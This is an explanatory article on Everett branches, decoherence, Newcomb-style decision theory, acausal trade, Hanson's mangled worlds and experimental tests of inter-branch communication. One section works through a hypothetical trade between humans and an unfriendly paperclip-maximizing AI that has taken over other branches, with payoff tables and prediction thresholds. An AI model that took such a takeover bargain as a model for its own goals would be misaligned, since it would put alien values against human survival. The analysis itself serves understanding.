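# Everett-Branch Interference and Acausal Trade with Unfriendly AI

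## Quantum branches, choice and trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Several researchers and forum writers have combined this idea with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps dividing into nearly independent histories. These are called Everett branches, after the physicist Hugh Everett, who proposed the interpretation in the 1950s. Most of this work is motivated by concern about unfriendly AI, a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, even if it bears no malice. If such an AI takes over in some branches while humans keep control in others, the two sides might have something to offer each other, and some writers have concluded that people should act on that prospect now. Related proposals involve sending messages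 between branches, or restraining an AI by promising to simulate it in the future.

The proposals differ greatly, but they rely on the same physics and the same disputed ideas about rational choice. A small mistake in either can reverse a conclusion.

### One measurement, two branches

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a state, and states can add together. A particle that could be in state 0 or in state 1 can also be in a superposition, a sum of the two in some proportion:

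α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

Physicists call the coefficients α and β amplitudes. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, a detector that distinguishes the two states will read 0 with probability 0.6², or 0.36, and 1 with probability 0.8², or 0.64.

Textbooks add a rule at this point: on measurement, the superposition collapses at random into one of its parts. Schrödinger's equation, which governs quantum states the rest of the time, contains no such jump. Everett dropped the collapse rule and applied the equation to the measuring device and the observer as well. Lawrence (2025), in *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios*, writes out the result, which with the numbers above comes to

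0.6 |0⟩|observer remembers 0⟩ + 0.8 |1⟩|observer remembers 1⟩

Everett modelled the observer as a machine with a memory. In each term of the sum, the memory holds only one reading, so the observer would report that the measurement had a single definite result. This matches the experience the textbook predicts, but without collapse. On the many-worlds interpretation, both terms are real. Each is an Everett branch, and its squared amplitude, here 0.36 or 0.64, is its branch weight.

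The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), last revised in June 2026, calls the same quantity the "measure of existence". People in a branch cannot feel its weight; a lamp looks as bright in a branch of weight 0.0001 as in any other. Weight stands in for probability, though defenders of the interpretation have to argue for that, since they believe every outcome happens. Counting branches would not work instead, because there is no exact moment at which one world becomes two and no sharp rule for how different two worlds must be. The number of branches therefore has no definite value, but their weights add up to 1 however finely they are divided.

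Before anything has recorded the particle's state, its two parts do affect each other. Suppose the experimenter instead tests whether the particle is in the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The amplitudes now add before the squaring, and the chance of a "yes" is (0.6 + 0.8)²/2 = 0.98. If the particle had been in either state 0 or state 1, with nobody knowing which, the chance would have been 0.5. The extra 0.48 is interference, a physical effect of one part of a quantum state on the outcomes seen in another.

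Interaction with the surroundings weakens the interference, a process called decoherence. An air molecule that bounces off the system leaves on a slightly different path depending on whether it met state 0 or state 1. This multiplies the interference by a factor r, which measures how similar the surroundings are in the two cases, and the chance of a "yes" becomes 0.5 + 0.48r. Even if each molecule carries away so little information that it multiplies r by 0.99, ten thousand molecules reduce r to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Far more molecules than that hit the needle of a laboratory instrument in a microsecond. Lawrence credits the theory of decoherence to physicists H. D. Zeh and W. H. Zurek, who worked it out in 1970 and 1981, and notes that the interference between large objects never quite reaches zero, though it is too small for anyone to observe.

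That is half of the reason why decohered branches have no practical effect on each other. The other half is that Schrödinger's equation is linear, so a sum of states develops as the sum of its parts, each developing separately. Each branch therefore unfolds just as it would if the other were absent. Interference can return only if two branches come back to the same state, particle for particle, with every record of their difference erased. Someone with complete control over a sealed laboratory and everybody in it could bring that about in principle, but nobody can do it in practice with a person or even an everyday object.

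This arithmetic doesn't require a belief in other worlds. Plenty of physicists accept decoherence and stay noncommittal about whether the other branch exists, and a few expect that some undiscovered process removes it. The latest poll, *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), reports the answers of 1,675 people who filled in an online questionnaire from *Physics Magazine* between July and September 2025. Of these, 35.7% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, which keeps the collapse rule, and 11.0% chose many-worlds, fewer than chose either "no opinion" or "other". Anyone could answer, so the figures describe the respondents and not the profession. In an earlier survey, *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers with recent papers involving quantum mechanics and got over 1,100 replies. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about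 Reality* gives that survey's results as 36% for Copenhagen and 15% for many-worlds. Only 24% of those respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. These polls don't show which interpretation is true, but an argument that needs many-worlds starts from a minority view, which even its supporters may not hold with much confidence.

### How another branch could matter to a choice

We will call the experimenter Ana. After the measurement there are two of her, Ana-0 and Ana-1, each in her own branch. An hour later, each wonders whether to give $100 to the victims of a flood that has struck in both branches.

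Nothing Ana-0 does can physically affect the victims in the other branch, so her money cannot reach them.

Correlation between decisions is harder to dismiss. The two women shared one brain an hour ago, so they will probably reason alike unless the detector's reading is relevant to charity. If Ana-0 decides to give, she has excellent evidence that Ana-1 is giving too. No signal has passed between them. Their choices match because they share a past, just as two printouts of the same file match.

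Ana-0 may also care, on moral grounds, whether the victims in the other branch get help. A person who thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs has no obvious reason to exclude suffering in other branches.

She may have an extra reason to give if she cares about the victims in the other branch and her choice is correlated with Ana-1's, because if she gives, help very probably arrives in both branches. Concern alone gives her no way to act, since those victims are out of reach, and the correlation doesn't matter to her if she is indifferent to the other branch. Whether the two together count as a reason is one of the main things decision theorists disagree about.

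People can affect every branch that descends from the present moment, but not a branch that has already split off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world as having a unique past and many futures. If Ana had set up the donation that morning, before the measurement, the money would have gone out in both branches through ordinary causation.

### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

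The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor fills two boxes and leaves before a player chooses to take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

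A follower of causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether or not it is full, so she takes both. A follower of logical decision theory (a family that includes functional, timeless and updateless decision theory) chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts it. The predictor had to model that procedure to predict her choice, so she expects the opaque box to be full if she takes only that box, and she leaves the $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. At these stakes, one-boxers average more whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

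Evidential decision theory, an older rival of causal decision theory, leads to the same choice for a different reason. Its followers prefer the act that would be the best news about the world.

The prisoner's dilemma between copies needs no predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting gets a player 1 more. But if the players are exact copies in identical rooms, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) takes cases like this as a strong reason to reject causal decision theory.

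Causal theorists reply that the copy was going to cooperate anyway, so the player who also cooperated gave up a point. Oesterheld concedes that no experiment can show them wrong, because the dispute is over what would have followed from choices that nobody made. Their position is common among philosophers. In a poll that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one, and specialists in decision theory leaned further towards both.

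A causal decision theorist who learns on Monday that someone will copy her on Tuesday should commit herself that day to cooperating, because a commitment made before the copying will cause what all the copies do. Oesterheld applies this argument to the many-worlds interpretation, on which near-copies of everyone constantly come into being. Even a causal theorist then has reason to commit now to cooperating with the people she will become in branches that have yet to separate. The argument does not cover aliens in distant galaxies or a branch that split from ours last year.

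### A trade with numbers

Acausal trade does not assume that the two sides are alike. Suppose humans control the future in one branch and care about living worlds. In another branch, the future is controlled by a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an unfriendly AI, which values only the number of paperclips. Each side can devote everything to its own goal, which gives it 10 units of value, or give up 1 of those units to produce 4 units of value for the other side. This exchange rate is plausible if the first concessions require little sacrifice. For example, sparing one inhabited planet would barely reduce the output of a galaxy-wide paperclip industry.

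| | AI shares | AI keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans share** | humans 13, AI 13 | humans 9, AI 14 |
| **Humans keep everything** | humans 14, AI 9 | humans 10, AI 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again. Two agents who ignored each other would end up with 10 each, though both would prefer the 13 they would get by sharing. To reach 13 without contact, each side has to predict the other well enough to tell a partner who would share from one who wouldn't. Each must also value what the other can supply. If the AI cares only about paperclips in its own branch, the clips humans make in theirs are worth 0 to it instead of 4, and it has no reason to trade. Finally, each side's action has to depend on the other's policy. If humans would share no matter what, the AI does better by keeping everything and collecting 14.

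How good must the predictions be? Write p for the chance that the partner shares if one's own policy is to share, and q for the chance that it shares if one's own policy is to keep everything. Sharing costs 1 and raises the expected benefit by 4(p − q), so it pays only if p − q exceeds 0.25. A partner who reads the other side's policy correctly nine times in ten, and answers in kind, gives p − q = 0.8, and the trade goes through. At six times in ten the difference is 0.2 and it fails. In general, for a cost c and a benefit b, the requirement is

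b(p − q) > c

The dispute over decision theory can be expressed in terms of p and q. A causal decision theorist holds that nothing done in one branch changes what happens in the other, so p equals q and sharing is always a loss.

When each side must predict the other, the reasoning can become circular, because what each side does depends on what it expects the other to do. Programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes avoid this problem. In a 2014 paper cited by Oesterheld, Barasz and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs playing each other find the proofs and cooperate. Humans cannot read the code of an AI that exists only in another branch, which helps explain why writers on acausal trade mostly have superintelligent AIs in mind on both sides.

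Oesterheld's own proposal avoids the modelling problem by returning to similarity. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once wrote to twenty people, offering each a choice between raising everybody else's payoff and raising only their own. In Oesterheld's simplified version, each person either gives $2 to each of the others or takes $5. If all twenty cooperate, they get $38 apiece, and if all defect, they get $5. By the rule above, cooperating earns more on average when 38(p − q) is more than 5, which means each of the others must be over about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate if one cooperates than if one defects.

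The threshold falls as the number of participants grows, and for a million others it is 2.5 in a million. Multiverse-wide cooperation relies on roughly this effect. If the universe is large enough to hold vast numbers of agents who reason about such problems the way we do, faint correlations with all of them could together matter more than everything we can cause directly. Oesterheld concludes that people should give some weight to the values of those distant agents, expecting them to do the same. The idea does not depend on many-worlds, because a very large or infinite ordinary universe would work as well as Everett branches.

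The low threshold is also a weakness, because nobody can measure a dependence of a few parts in a million between strangers, or be sure that it isn't zero. Hofstadter's real participants were people he knew, and fourteen of the twenty defected. Those who cooperated mostly gave reasons unrelated to correlated choice. If a participant learns from a reliable source how the others have answered, her own answer is no longer evidence about theirs, and p − q drops to nearly zero. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on this kind of cooperation lists work up to 2025 and states that the subject is not currently one of the organisation's priorities.

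### Possible futures and Everett branches

A possible future, in the sense of something that might happen for all we know, reflects uncertainty about the facts, while an Everett branch is an alternative that the quantum state actually contains, if many-worlds is true. People who think about many-worlds easily slip from "this might happen" to "this happens in some branch", but the first doesn't imply the second. For example, someone who has never looked up the trillionth digit of π should think it equally likely to be odd or even, though the digit is the same in every branch.

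A puzzle known as counterfactual mugging shows why the difference matters. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the player for $100. On heads it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she must decide whether to pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Oesterheld favours following the policy that looked best before the result was known, a stance called updatelessness. If a quantum event decided the toss and many-worlds is true, refusing costs the player's counterpart in another branch $10,000. If the predictor used a digit of π instead, no such counterpart exists. An updateless player may pay in both cases, but a player who pays only out of concern for her counterpart has a reason to do so only in the quantum case.

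Forecasts about AI mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose someone gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI. She might mean that the outcome depends on accidents that quantum events will decide, so that humanity survives in about half of the future branches by weight. Or she might think that building a safe AI is either easy, so that humanity survives in 99% of the branches by weight, or very hard, so that it survives in 1%. If she considers these two possibilities equally likely, her estimate is also 50%.

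Nearly any outcome that physics permits will have some weight somewhere, so even in the hard case a few branches succeed. If success and failure split the weight evenly, each successful branch has one failed branch of equal weight to bargain with. In the hard case, failures outweigh successes 99 to 1, so each successful branch has to divide whatever it could offer an unfriendly AI among 99 failed branches of equal weight.

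## Interference that would destroy small branches

Decoherence never removes interference completely, but physicists normally treat the remainder as too small to matter. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it could matter greatly to an extremely small branch. In his "mangled worlds" proposal, leftover interference from a large branch can overwhelm a small one, and the people in the small branch then die or end up with memories that belong to the large one. Hanson (2001) proposed this destruction in *When Worlds Collide* as part of a solution to a problem about probability, not as a warning.

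### The trouble with counting branches

The squared-amplitude rule for probabilities is called the Born rule, after the physicist Max Born. Experiments confirm it very precisely. But counting the branches in which an outcome happens, the obvious way to get its probability on the many-worlds interpretation, gives the wrong answer.

In *Unified Quantum Dynamics*, Weidner (2025) considers 1,000 measurements, each of which gives 1 with weight 0.2 and 0 with weight 0.8. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results has its own branch. By the Born rule, the experimenter will almost certainly see between 100 and 300 ones; the chance of any other total is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Yet fewer than one branch in 10³⁷ has a total in that range. Most branches have about 500 ones, whatever the amplitudes are, because most sequences of zeros and ones do. If we lived in a typical branch, our laboratory records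 would look very different from the ones we have.

Many defenders of many-worlds answer that the weight of a branch is its probability. Hanson rejects this in a plain-language summary, also called *When Worlds Collide* (2003). He argues that the Schrödinger equation is supposed to cover everything that happens, so nobody is free to choose a probability rule to go with it. He also argues that it doesn't help to say people ought to care more about heavier branches, because even if our ancestors should have cared more about our branch than about the others, we should still be surprised to find ourselves in such a rare one.

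Weidner also cites the philosopher David Wallace's objection that branch counts depend on how one models the system. Hanson replies that entropy is also a count of states that depends on such choices, yet thermodynamics still works. This reply is fair as long as every outcome is divided about equally finely. If one outcome led to far more later splitting than the other, a plain count could give almost any result.

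### How a large branch could swamp a small one

Take a large branch of weight M and a small one of weight m. The interference between them appears in the equations as a cross term, whose size is at most

ε√(Mm)

Here ε is the coherence that remains after decoherence. If ε is 10⁻⁴⁴, M is 1 and m is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the cross term can be as large as 10⁻⁴⁴ × 10⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁹⁴. This is negligible compared with the weight of the large branch but a million times the weight of the small one. In general, the cross term can exceed the small branch's weight when m/M is below ε².

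*Drift-Diffusion in Mangled Worlds Quantum Mechanics* (Hanson, 2003) argues that a large branch can drive what happens in a much smaller one. The Schrödinger equation remains linear, and the small branch's own part of the state still develops as it would have alone. But Hanson counts everything in the state that fits a given macroscopic description as one branch, so a tiny leak from the large branch can add more amplitude to the small branch than it had on its own. He considers it plausible that observers in the small branch are destroyed or turn into observers who remember the large branch's history.

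For this to happen, branch sizes must spread apart faster than decoherence suppresses the cross terms. Under repeated unequal splitting, the typical ratio between the sizes of two random branches grows as e^√(wt), where t is time and w measures how fast the splits spread the sizes out. If ε kept falling exponentially with time, it would eventually shrink faster than this ratio grows, and no branch would ever be mangled. Hanson therefore relies on the models physicists have solved so far, in which ε drops very fast at first but typically levels off at a small value above zero.

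### Where the cutoff has to fall

Destroying small branches produces the Born rule only if the cutoff falls in the right place. Weidner's 1,000 measurements can show where that is.

Each extra 1 in the record divides a branch's weight by four. The typical branch by count has 500 ones and a weight of about 10⁻³⁹⁸. But most of the total weight belongs to branches with about 200 ones, each of which has a weight of about 10⁻²¹⁷, roughly 10¹⁸¹ times larger.

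Suppose that every branch with more than 200 ones is too small to survive. Only about one branch in 10⁸⁵ remains, but together the survivors hold about half of the total weight. The experimenter then makes one more measurement. Recording a 1 shrinks a branch four times as much as recording a 0, so a branch that records a 1 survives only if it had at most 199 ones before, while a branch that records a 0 survives if it had at most 200. There are four times as many branches with up to 200 ones as with up to 199, so survivors that record a 0 outnumber those that record a 1 by four to one, as the Born rule requires.

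| Cutoff at | Weight of a branch there | Survivors recording 0 for each one recording 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ones | 10⁻²¹⁷ | 4.0 |
| 300 ones | 10⁻²⁷⁸ | 2.3 |
| 500 ones | 10⁻³⁹⁸ | 1.05 |

If the cutoff is at 500 ones, the size of the median branch, the survivors see nearly equal frequencies, which is the original problem. Hanson needs a cutoff much nearer to the size at which half the total weight lies in larger branches. Around that size, branches that are four times larger are about four times rarer, so counting branches gives the right frequencies.

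In general, if an outcome turns each branch into G branches, each F times the size of the original, the number of survivors is proportional to FG, which is the outcome's share of the weight. This partly answers Wallace, because dividing an outcome a thousand times more finely multiplies G by 1,000 and divides F by 1,000, so the number of survivors stays the same.

Hanson's full model includes the enormous number of splits outside any experiment, and it reproduces the Born rule closely but not exactly. The surviving count differs from FG by a factor of erfc(−ln F/√(2wt)), where erfc is a standard function that equals 1 at zero and decreases from there. In Hanson's example, wt = 10¹⁰, and an outcome with weight F = 1/5 would occur about 13 parts in a million too rarely. An outcome would be three times too rare only if F were below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰.

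### What remains unproved

Hanson acknowledges that much of this is conjecture. He assumes that mangling is sudden and irreversible, and that it begins within a narrow range of branch sizes. He also assumes that this range stays close to the middle of the distribution of weight, reasoning that the weight of some branches mangles others. The proposal favours branches that have split less, so he must also assume that our branch has almost the lowest possible rate of decoherence. He accepts that these predictions "may well turn out to be false". In principle, physicists could check them without new experiments by calculating how familiar systems behave under standard quantum mechanics.

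Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, calls the uniform cutoff "highly dubious" and points out that the coupling between macroscopically different branches must be very small. For one branch to drive another, a dead cat would in effect have to tunnel into a living one. This weak coupling seems the most serious difficulty with the mechanism, because a large cross term affects the small branch only if the laws of motion also connect the two macroscopic states. Hanson's model of drifting sizes assumes that mangling occurs but does not derive the strength of that connection.

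Destroying small branches might also conflict with relativity. Vaidman (2016), in *All is Psi*, considers a particle whose wave function extends over several places. The chances of finding it in each place add up to 1, so if someone could change the chance in one place by a local operation, the chance elsewhere would change too. With enough identical particles, this could be used to send a signal faster than light. According to Weidner, Vaidman raises the same objection to schemes that prune low-amplitude branches, including Hanson's. Weidner grants that the issue needs further study. Hanson's departures from the Born rule are tiny, but even a tiny departure would raise the problem if someone could control it.

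Weidner's own theory keeps most of Hanson's mathematics but drops the mangling. He changes the Schrödinger equation so that very small branches vanish. This avoids Mallah's objection but requires new physics, whose cause Weidner leaves open, whereas the main appeal of Hanson's theory was that it required no new physics.

Some recent simulations look more encouraging. Strasberg and Schindler (2023), in *Shearing Off the Tree*, followed a model quantum system through up to 250 steps, with two possible results at each. At 250 steps there are about 10⁷⁵ histories, far too many to all stay separate in a state space of at most 25,000 dimensions. Histories with roughly the frequencies the Born rule predicts stayed decoherent, while those with very different frequencies began to interfere strongly again. Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records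 in Isolated Quantum Systems*, found the same pattern in a model with up to 60,000 dimensions and describe it as close to Hanson's mangled worlds.

In these simulations, however, interference returns for histories because their frequencies are unusual, not because they are small. Strasberg and colleagues reject the idea of cutting away low-weight branches, because in their model the weights of individual histories are not concentrated on the ones that obey the Born rule. They consider the derivation of the rule an open problem, and they do not know whether such long histories matter in the real universe, whose state space may be infinite. So the simulations make it more credible that decohered histories can interfere again, but they give little support to Hanson's size cutoff.

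### If Hanson were right

How alarming the proposal is depends on whether one counts branches or weighs them. In Hanson's model, the unmangled share of all branches shrinks exponentially, so nearly all of anyone's successors are soon mangled. The losses are much milder by weight. The same equations imply that the survivors' combined weight eventually falls only as 1/√t, so halving it takes another three times as long as has already passed. Someone who thinks weight is what matters can be fairly relaxed about this, but has little need of Hanson's proposal, which is meant to derive the Born rule from counting branches.

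Hardly anything people do would change the danger. Branches split whenever air molecules bounce off a rock, and human decisions add almost nothing to the total amount of splitting. With wt at 10¹⁰, branches commonly differ in size by factors of around 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰, while seeing a one-in-a-million experimental result puts the experimenter in a branch smaller than before by a factor of only 10⁶. Avoiding quantum experiments would therefore be pointless as a safety measure. Slowing decoherence would help in principle, but Hanson already has to assume that our branch's decoherence rate is nearly as low as it can be. His longer paper also suggests error correction as a possible form of resistance, but this is far from a usable method.

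People also could not improve their prospects by splitting the branch many times after a good outcome. This would multiply the fortunate observers, but each new branch would be proportionally smaller and so closer to the cutoff below which interference destroys it. The number of survivors would stay almost the same. Those survivors see frequencies very close to the Born rule's, so ordinary calculations of expected benefit still apply with almost no change.

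Survivors would probably notice nothing. Hanson needs mangling to be sudden and permanent because our world doesn't look partly mangled and has no record of such a period. A long history without incident shouldn't reassure us, because every survivor would have one. The victims would be gone or would remember something else. Hanson does allow that the Born rule could fail briefly in branches that are about to be mangled, so a run of bizarre laboratory results might serve as a warning. But recently completed experiments also agree with the rule, which suggests that any such interval is very short. Theoretical calculations are a safer place to look for evidence, as are extremely precise tests that might detect the small permanent deviation.

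The alarm came mostly from journalists. Hanson's summary lists three news items from 2006, including New Scientist's "Is our universe about to be mangled?" and "The End Is Coming - For One Of Yourselves". A blog post from that February, *Many mangled worlds?* (2006), quotes the New Scientist article as suggesting that a larger universe may one day obliterate or assimilate ours, and says the article misses the point of Hanson's work. Hanson, Weidner, and Strasberg and colleagues recommend no precautions. No identifiable researcher or organisation appears to have drawn a practical conclusion about risk from mangled worlds.

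## Messages between branches

Even if Hanson is right about mangled worlds, nobody could use them to send a message, because nobody can choose what reaches the small branch when the large one overwhelms it. Physicists have described two ways to affect another branch on purpose. The first, the Everett phone, requires a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics, for which experiments have found no evidence. The second, a protocol that the Oxford physicist Maria Violaris published in 2026, works within ordinary quantum mechanics, but someone would have to run a sealed laboratory backwards with an observer inside.

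### Weinberg's nonlinear theory

In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a modified quantum mechanics, partly to give experimenters an alternative to test the standard theory against. In standard quantum mechanics, the rule for how a state changes doesn't depend on the state. In Weinberg's theory it does, and *Why quantum dynamics is linear* reduces the whole theory to that one change. As a result, a sum of states no longer evolves into the sum of what each state would become separately.

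Take an ion with two energy levels, 0 and 1, in a superposition whose share in level 1 is a. The two parts oscillate at different rates, and experimenters can measure the difference between the rates as a frequency. In the standard theory this is a fixed number ν₀, whatever a is. With the simplest nonlinear term that Weinberg's theory allows for such an ion, it becomes

ν = ν₀ − 4(ε/h)a

where h is Planck's constant and ε is the strength of the nonlinearity. Weinberg did not predict a value for ε. If it is zero, ordinary quantum mechanics returns.

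The physicist Nicolas Gisin soon showed that a theory like this permits signals faster than light. Bollinger, Heinzen and colleagues, in *Atomic Physics Tests of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, worked out an example with a beryllium ion. A source entangles the ion with an electron and sends the electron to a distant experimenter. If he measures the electron's spin vertically, the ion ends up in level 0 or level 1, with equal chances. If he measures it sideways, the ion ends up in an equal superposition of the two. Ordinarily, nobody holding the ion could tell which he did. But suppose the person with the ion applies a weak radio pulse tuned to the frequency of an ion in level 0. In Weinberg's theory, the pulse starts to lift an ion out of level 0 but has no effect on an ion in level 1 or in an equal superposition, because their frequencies are different. More than half of the ions will then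 be found in level 1 after vertical measurements, compared with exactly half after sideways ones. With enough pairs, the person holding the ions can therefore tell which measurement the experimenter chose.

Joseph Polchinski, a colleague of Weinberg's at the University of Texas, worked out how the theory would have to change to prevent this. *Time and M-theory* (2007) presents his formula alongside Weinberg's. Weinberg applies the nonlinear term to each possible distant result and then averages, while Polchinski averages first. For the ion, the nonlinear term is proportional to a². After a vertical measurement, a is 0 or 1, so Weinberg's order gives (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5. After a sideways measurement, a is 0.5 either way, so it gives 0.25, and this difference carries the signal. Polchinski's order averages a to 0.5 in both cases and then squares it to get 0.25, so the choice of measurement no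 longer sends a signal.

However, the average must include everything outside the ion, even the experimenters. After a physicist measures the ion and writes down the result, the ion still responds to what happened to it in the branch with the other result. In *Weinberg's nonlinear quantum mechanics and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox*, Polchinski (1991) concluded that forbidding faster-than-light signals in a nonlinear theory necessarily leads to communication between branches. He called a device that would exploit this an Everett phone.

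### How the phone would work

Ana, the experimenter from the earlier examples, could build one from this ion. She first chooses a code, then puts the ion in an equal superposition and measures it. There are now two of her, Ana-0 and Ana-1, each in a branch of weight one half.

Ana-1 sends "no" by leaving her ion in level 1, or "yes" by moving it down to level 0. Meanwhile, Ana-0 puts her own ion into an equal superposition and measures its frequency. Under Polchinski's rule, that frequency depends on the average of a across the two branches, which is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 for "no" and (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 for "yes". The two frequencies differ by 2ε/h. If Ana-0 can measure a difference that small, she can read Ana-1's answer from the other branch.

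Decoherence doesn't stop the phone from working, even if the air in the room records Ana's result a billion times over. Interference requires the surroundings in the two branches to be nearly alike, but the average of a depends only on the branch weights. If the sender's branch has weight w instead of one half, the two frequencies differ by 4w(ε/h), so a signal from a very small branch is very faint.

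Polchinski's result has some exceptions. One, mentioned in *One World, One Reality* (2009), requires the nonlinear interactions to take a special form in one preferred frame of reference, which conflicts somewhat with relativity. *A natural cure for causality violations in Newton-Schrödinger equation* (2018) reconstructs the phone in a nonlinear theory of gravity and finds that a built-in loss of predictability severely limits it once the branches differ in the positions of large masses. In ordinary quantum mechanics the main interpretations predict the same results, but *Different interpretations of quantum mechanics make different predictions in non-linear quantum mechanics* (2017) argues that this agreement does not hold in a nonlinear theory, and that many of the resulting versions do not allow faster-than-light signals. If measurement collapses the state, as the Copenhagen interpretation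 holds, there is no other branch to communicate with.

### The tests around 1990

Experimenters started looking for Weinberg's effect almost immediately. Bollinger's group, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in Colorado, trapped between 5,000 and 10,000 beryllium ions and cooled them to within a quarter of a degree of absolute zero. They used two energy levels whose transition frequency, about 303 megahertz, barely responds to small changes in the magnetic field. One radio pulse put the ions into a superposition of the two levels. The group left the ions undisturbed for up to 100 seconds, then used a second pulse to convert the accumulated phase into the number of ions in each level.

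The group alternated between two superpositions, one with about 76% in level 1 and the other with about 24%, and checked whether the frequency changed. *Precise spectroscopy for fundamental physics* (Itano, Bergquist and colleagues, 1993) reports an average difference of 3.8 ± 8.3 millionths of a hertz, which is consistent with zero. The measurement took about 110 hours of data. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the result limits ε/h to 5.8 millionths of a hertz, an energy less than 4 parts in 10²⁷ of the binding energy per particle in the beryllium nucleus. Other groups got limits between 1.5 and 8.9 millionths of a hertz with neon, mercury and hydrogen.

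At the beryllium limit, Ana's "yes" and "no" frequencies would differ by less than 12 millionths of a hertz. Oscillations at the two frequencies would take half a day to move half a cycle out of step, so a phone of this kind would be extremely slow.

But the limits may be weaker than they look. Bollinger and colleagues report Polchinski's point that if the state never collapses, any nonlinear effect may be diluted. The effect would depend on an average over all branches, including those in which nobody built the trap, so a trapped ion might respond only weakly to its own superposition. In *Quantum Telephones to Other Universes, to Times Past*, a magazine column for science fiction readers, Cramer (1991) gave another reason not to rule out nonlinearity. He expected any nonlinearity to appear only at energies much higher than the tiny ones involved in atomic transitions.

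In 1995 the physicist Rainer Plaga suggested that communication between branches doesn't require a nonlinear theory. In his plan, an experimenter isolates an ion in a trap and then measures another quantum system. If the result is 1, she excites the ion. If it is 0, she leaves the ion alone and checks whether it has become excited anyway. Plaga reasoned that because the ion was isolated, it would not yet have split along with the rest of the laboratory, so the experimenters in both branches would have access to it. His *Proposal for an experimental test of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics* estimated that communication would be possible for minutes with existing equipment, limited mainly by residual gas in the trap.

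This doesn't work if quantum mechanics is linear, as Plaga assumed. Before anyone touches the ion, the state is

(|Ana-0⟩|ion calm⟩ + |Ana-1⟩|ion calm⟩)/√2

and after Ana-1 excites it, the state is

(|Ana-0⟩|ion calm⟩ + |Ana-1⟩|ion excited⟩)/√2

As Plaga said, the ion starts out in the same state in both branches. But exciting it changes only the second term of the superposition, so Ana-0 will always find the ion unexcited, however good her vacuum is.

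### The causal theory and its tests

*A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics* (Kaplan and Rajendran, 2021) revived interest in the Everett phone. It adds the nonlinearity to quantum field theory, in which effects already spread no faster than light. In the resulting theory, a charged particle responds to the electromagnetic field in its own branch plus a small extra field, equal to ε times the field's average over the entire quantum state. (Unlike Weinberg's ε, this one is a pure number.) The theory automatically has the additive structure that Polchinski had demanded, and it also allows the Everett phone.

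Most earlier tests also constrain the theory only weakly. The extra field weakens as the whole atom's position spreads out, and in those experiments the atoms were spread over distances much greater than their own size. Broz, You and colleagues (2022), in *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry*, cite a limit on ε of only about 10⁻² from precise measurements of hydrogen. They got a far better limit by holding a single calcium ion in a tight trap and putting its vibration into a superposition of the lowest two states. If the theory were right, the electric field of one part of the superposition would disturb the other by an amount that depends on their relative weights. The group compared superpositions with 20% and 80% in the lowest state, letting each run for 15 milliseconds at a time, and found ε = (5 ± 5.4) × 10⁻¹².

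That experiment relied on keeping the superposition intact, so it tested the theory but could not send messages between branches. *Experimental limit on non-linear state-dependent terms in quantum theory* (Polkovnikov, Gramolin and colleagues, 2022) describes a device that could, if the theory is right. A computer processed about 100,000 random bits, one every two seconds. When the bit was 1, it applied 3 volts to a voltmeter, and when the bit was 0, it opened a switch to disconnect the source and recorded whatever voltage remained. If the bit came from measuring a qubit (a quantum system with two states) in an equal superposition, then under many-worlds there is another branch of equal weight in which the bit was 1 and the 3 volts are on. The voltmeter should then show ε × ½ × 3 volts with the switch open.

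Some voltage always leaks through an open switch, so the group needed a comparison. They used 60,000 bits from an ordinary random-number program, which should create no branch with the opposite bit, along with 30,000 from an IBM quantum processor and 10,717 from the spin of a nitrogen nucleus in a diamond. The computer shuffled them together, and nobody knew which source each bit came from until the analysis was fixed. With the switch open, the average reading was −0.307 ± 0.020 billionths of a volt for the ordinary bits, −0.316 ± 0.029 for IBM's and −0.302 ± 0.047 for the diamond's. The switch leaked slightly, and the other branch contributed nothing measurable. The limit on ε was 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, with 90% confidence.

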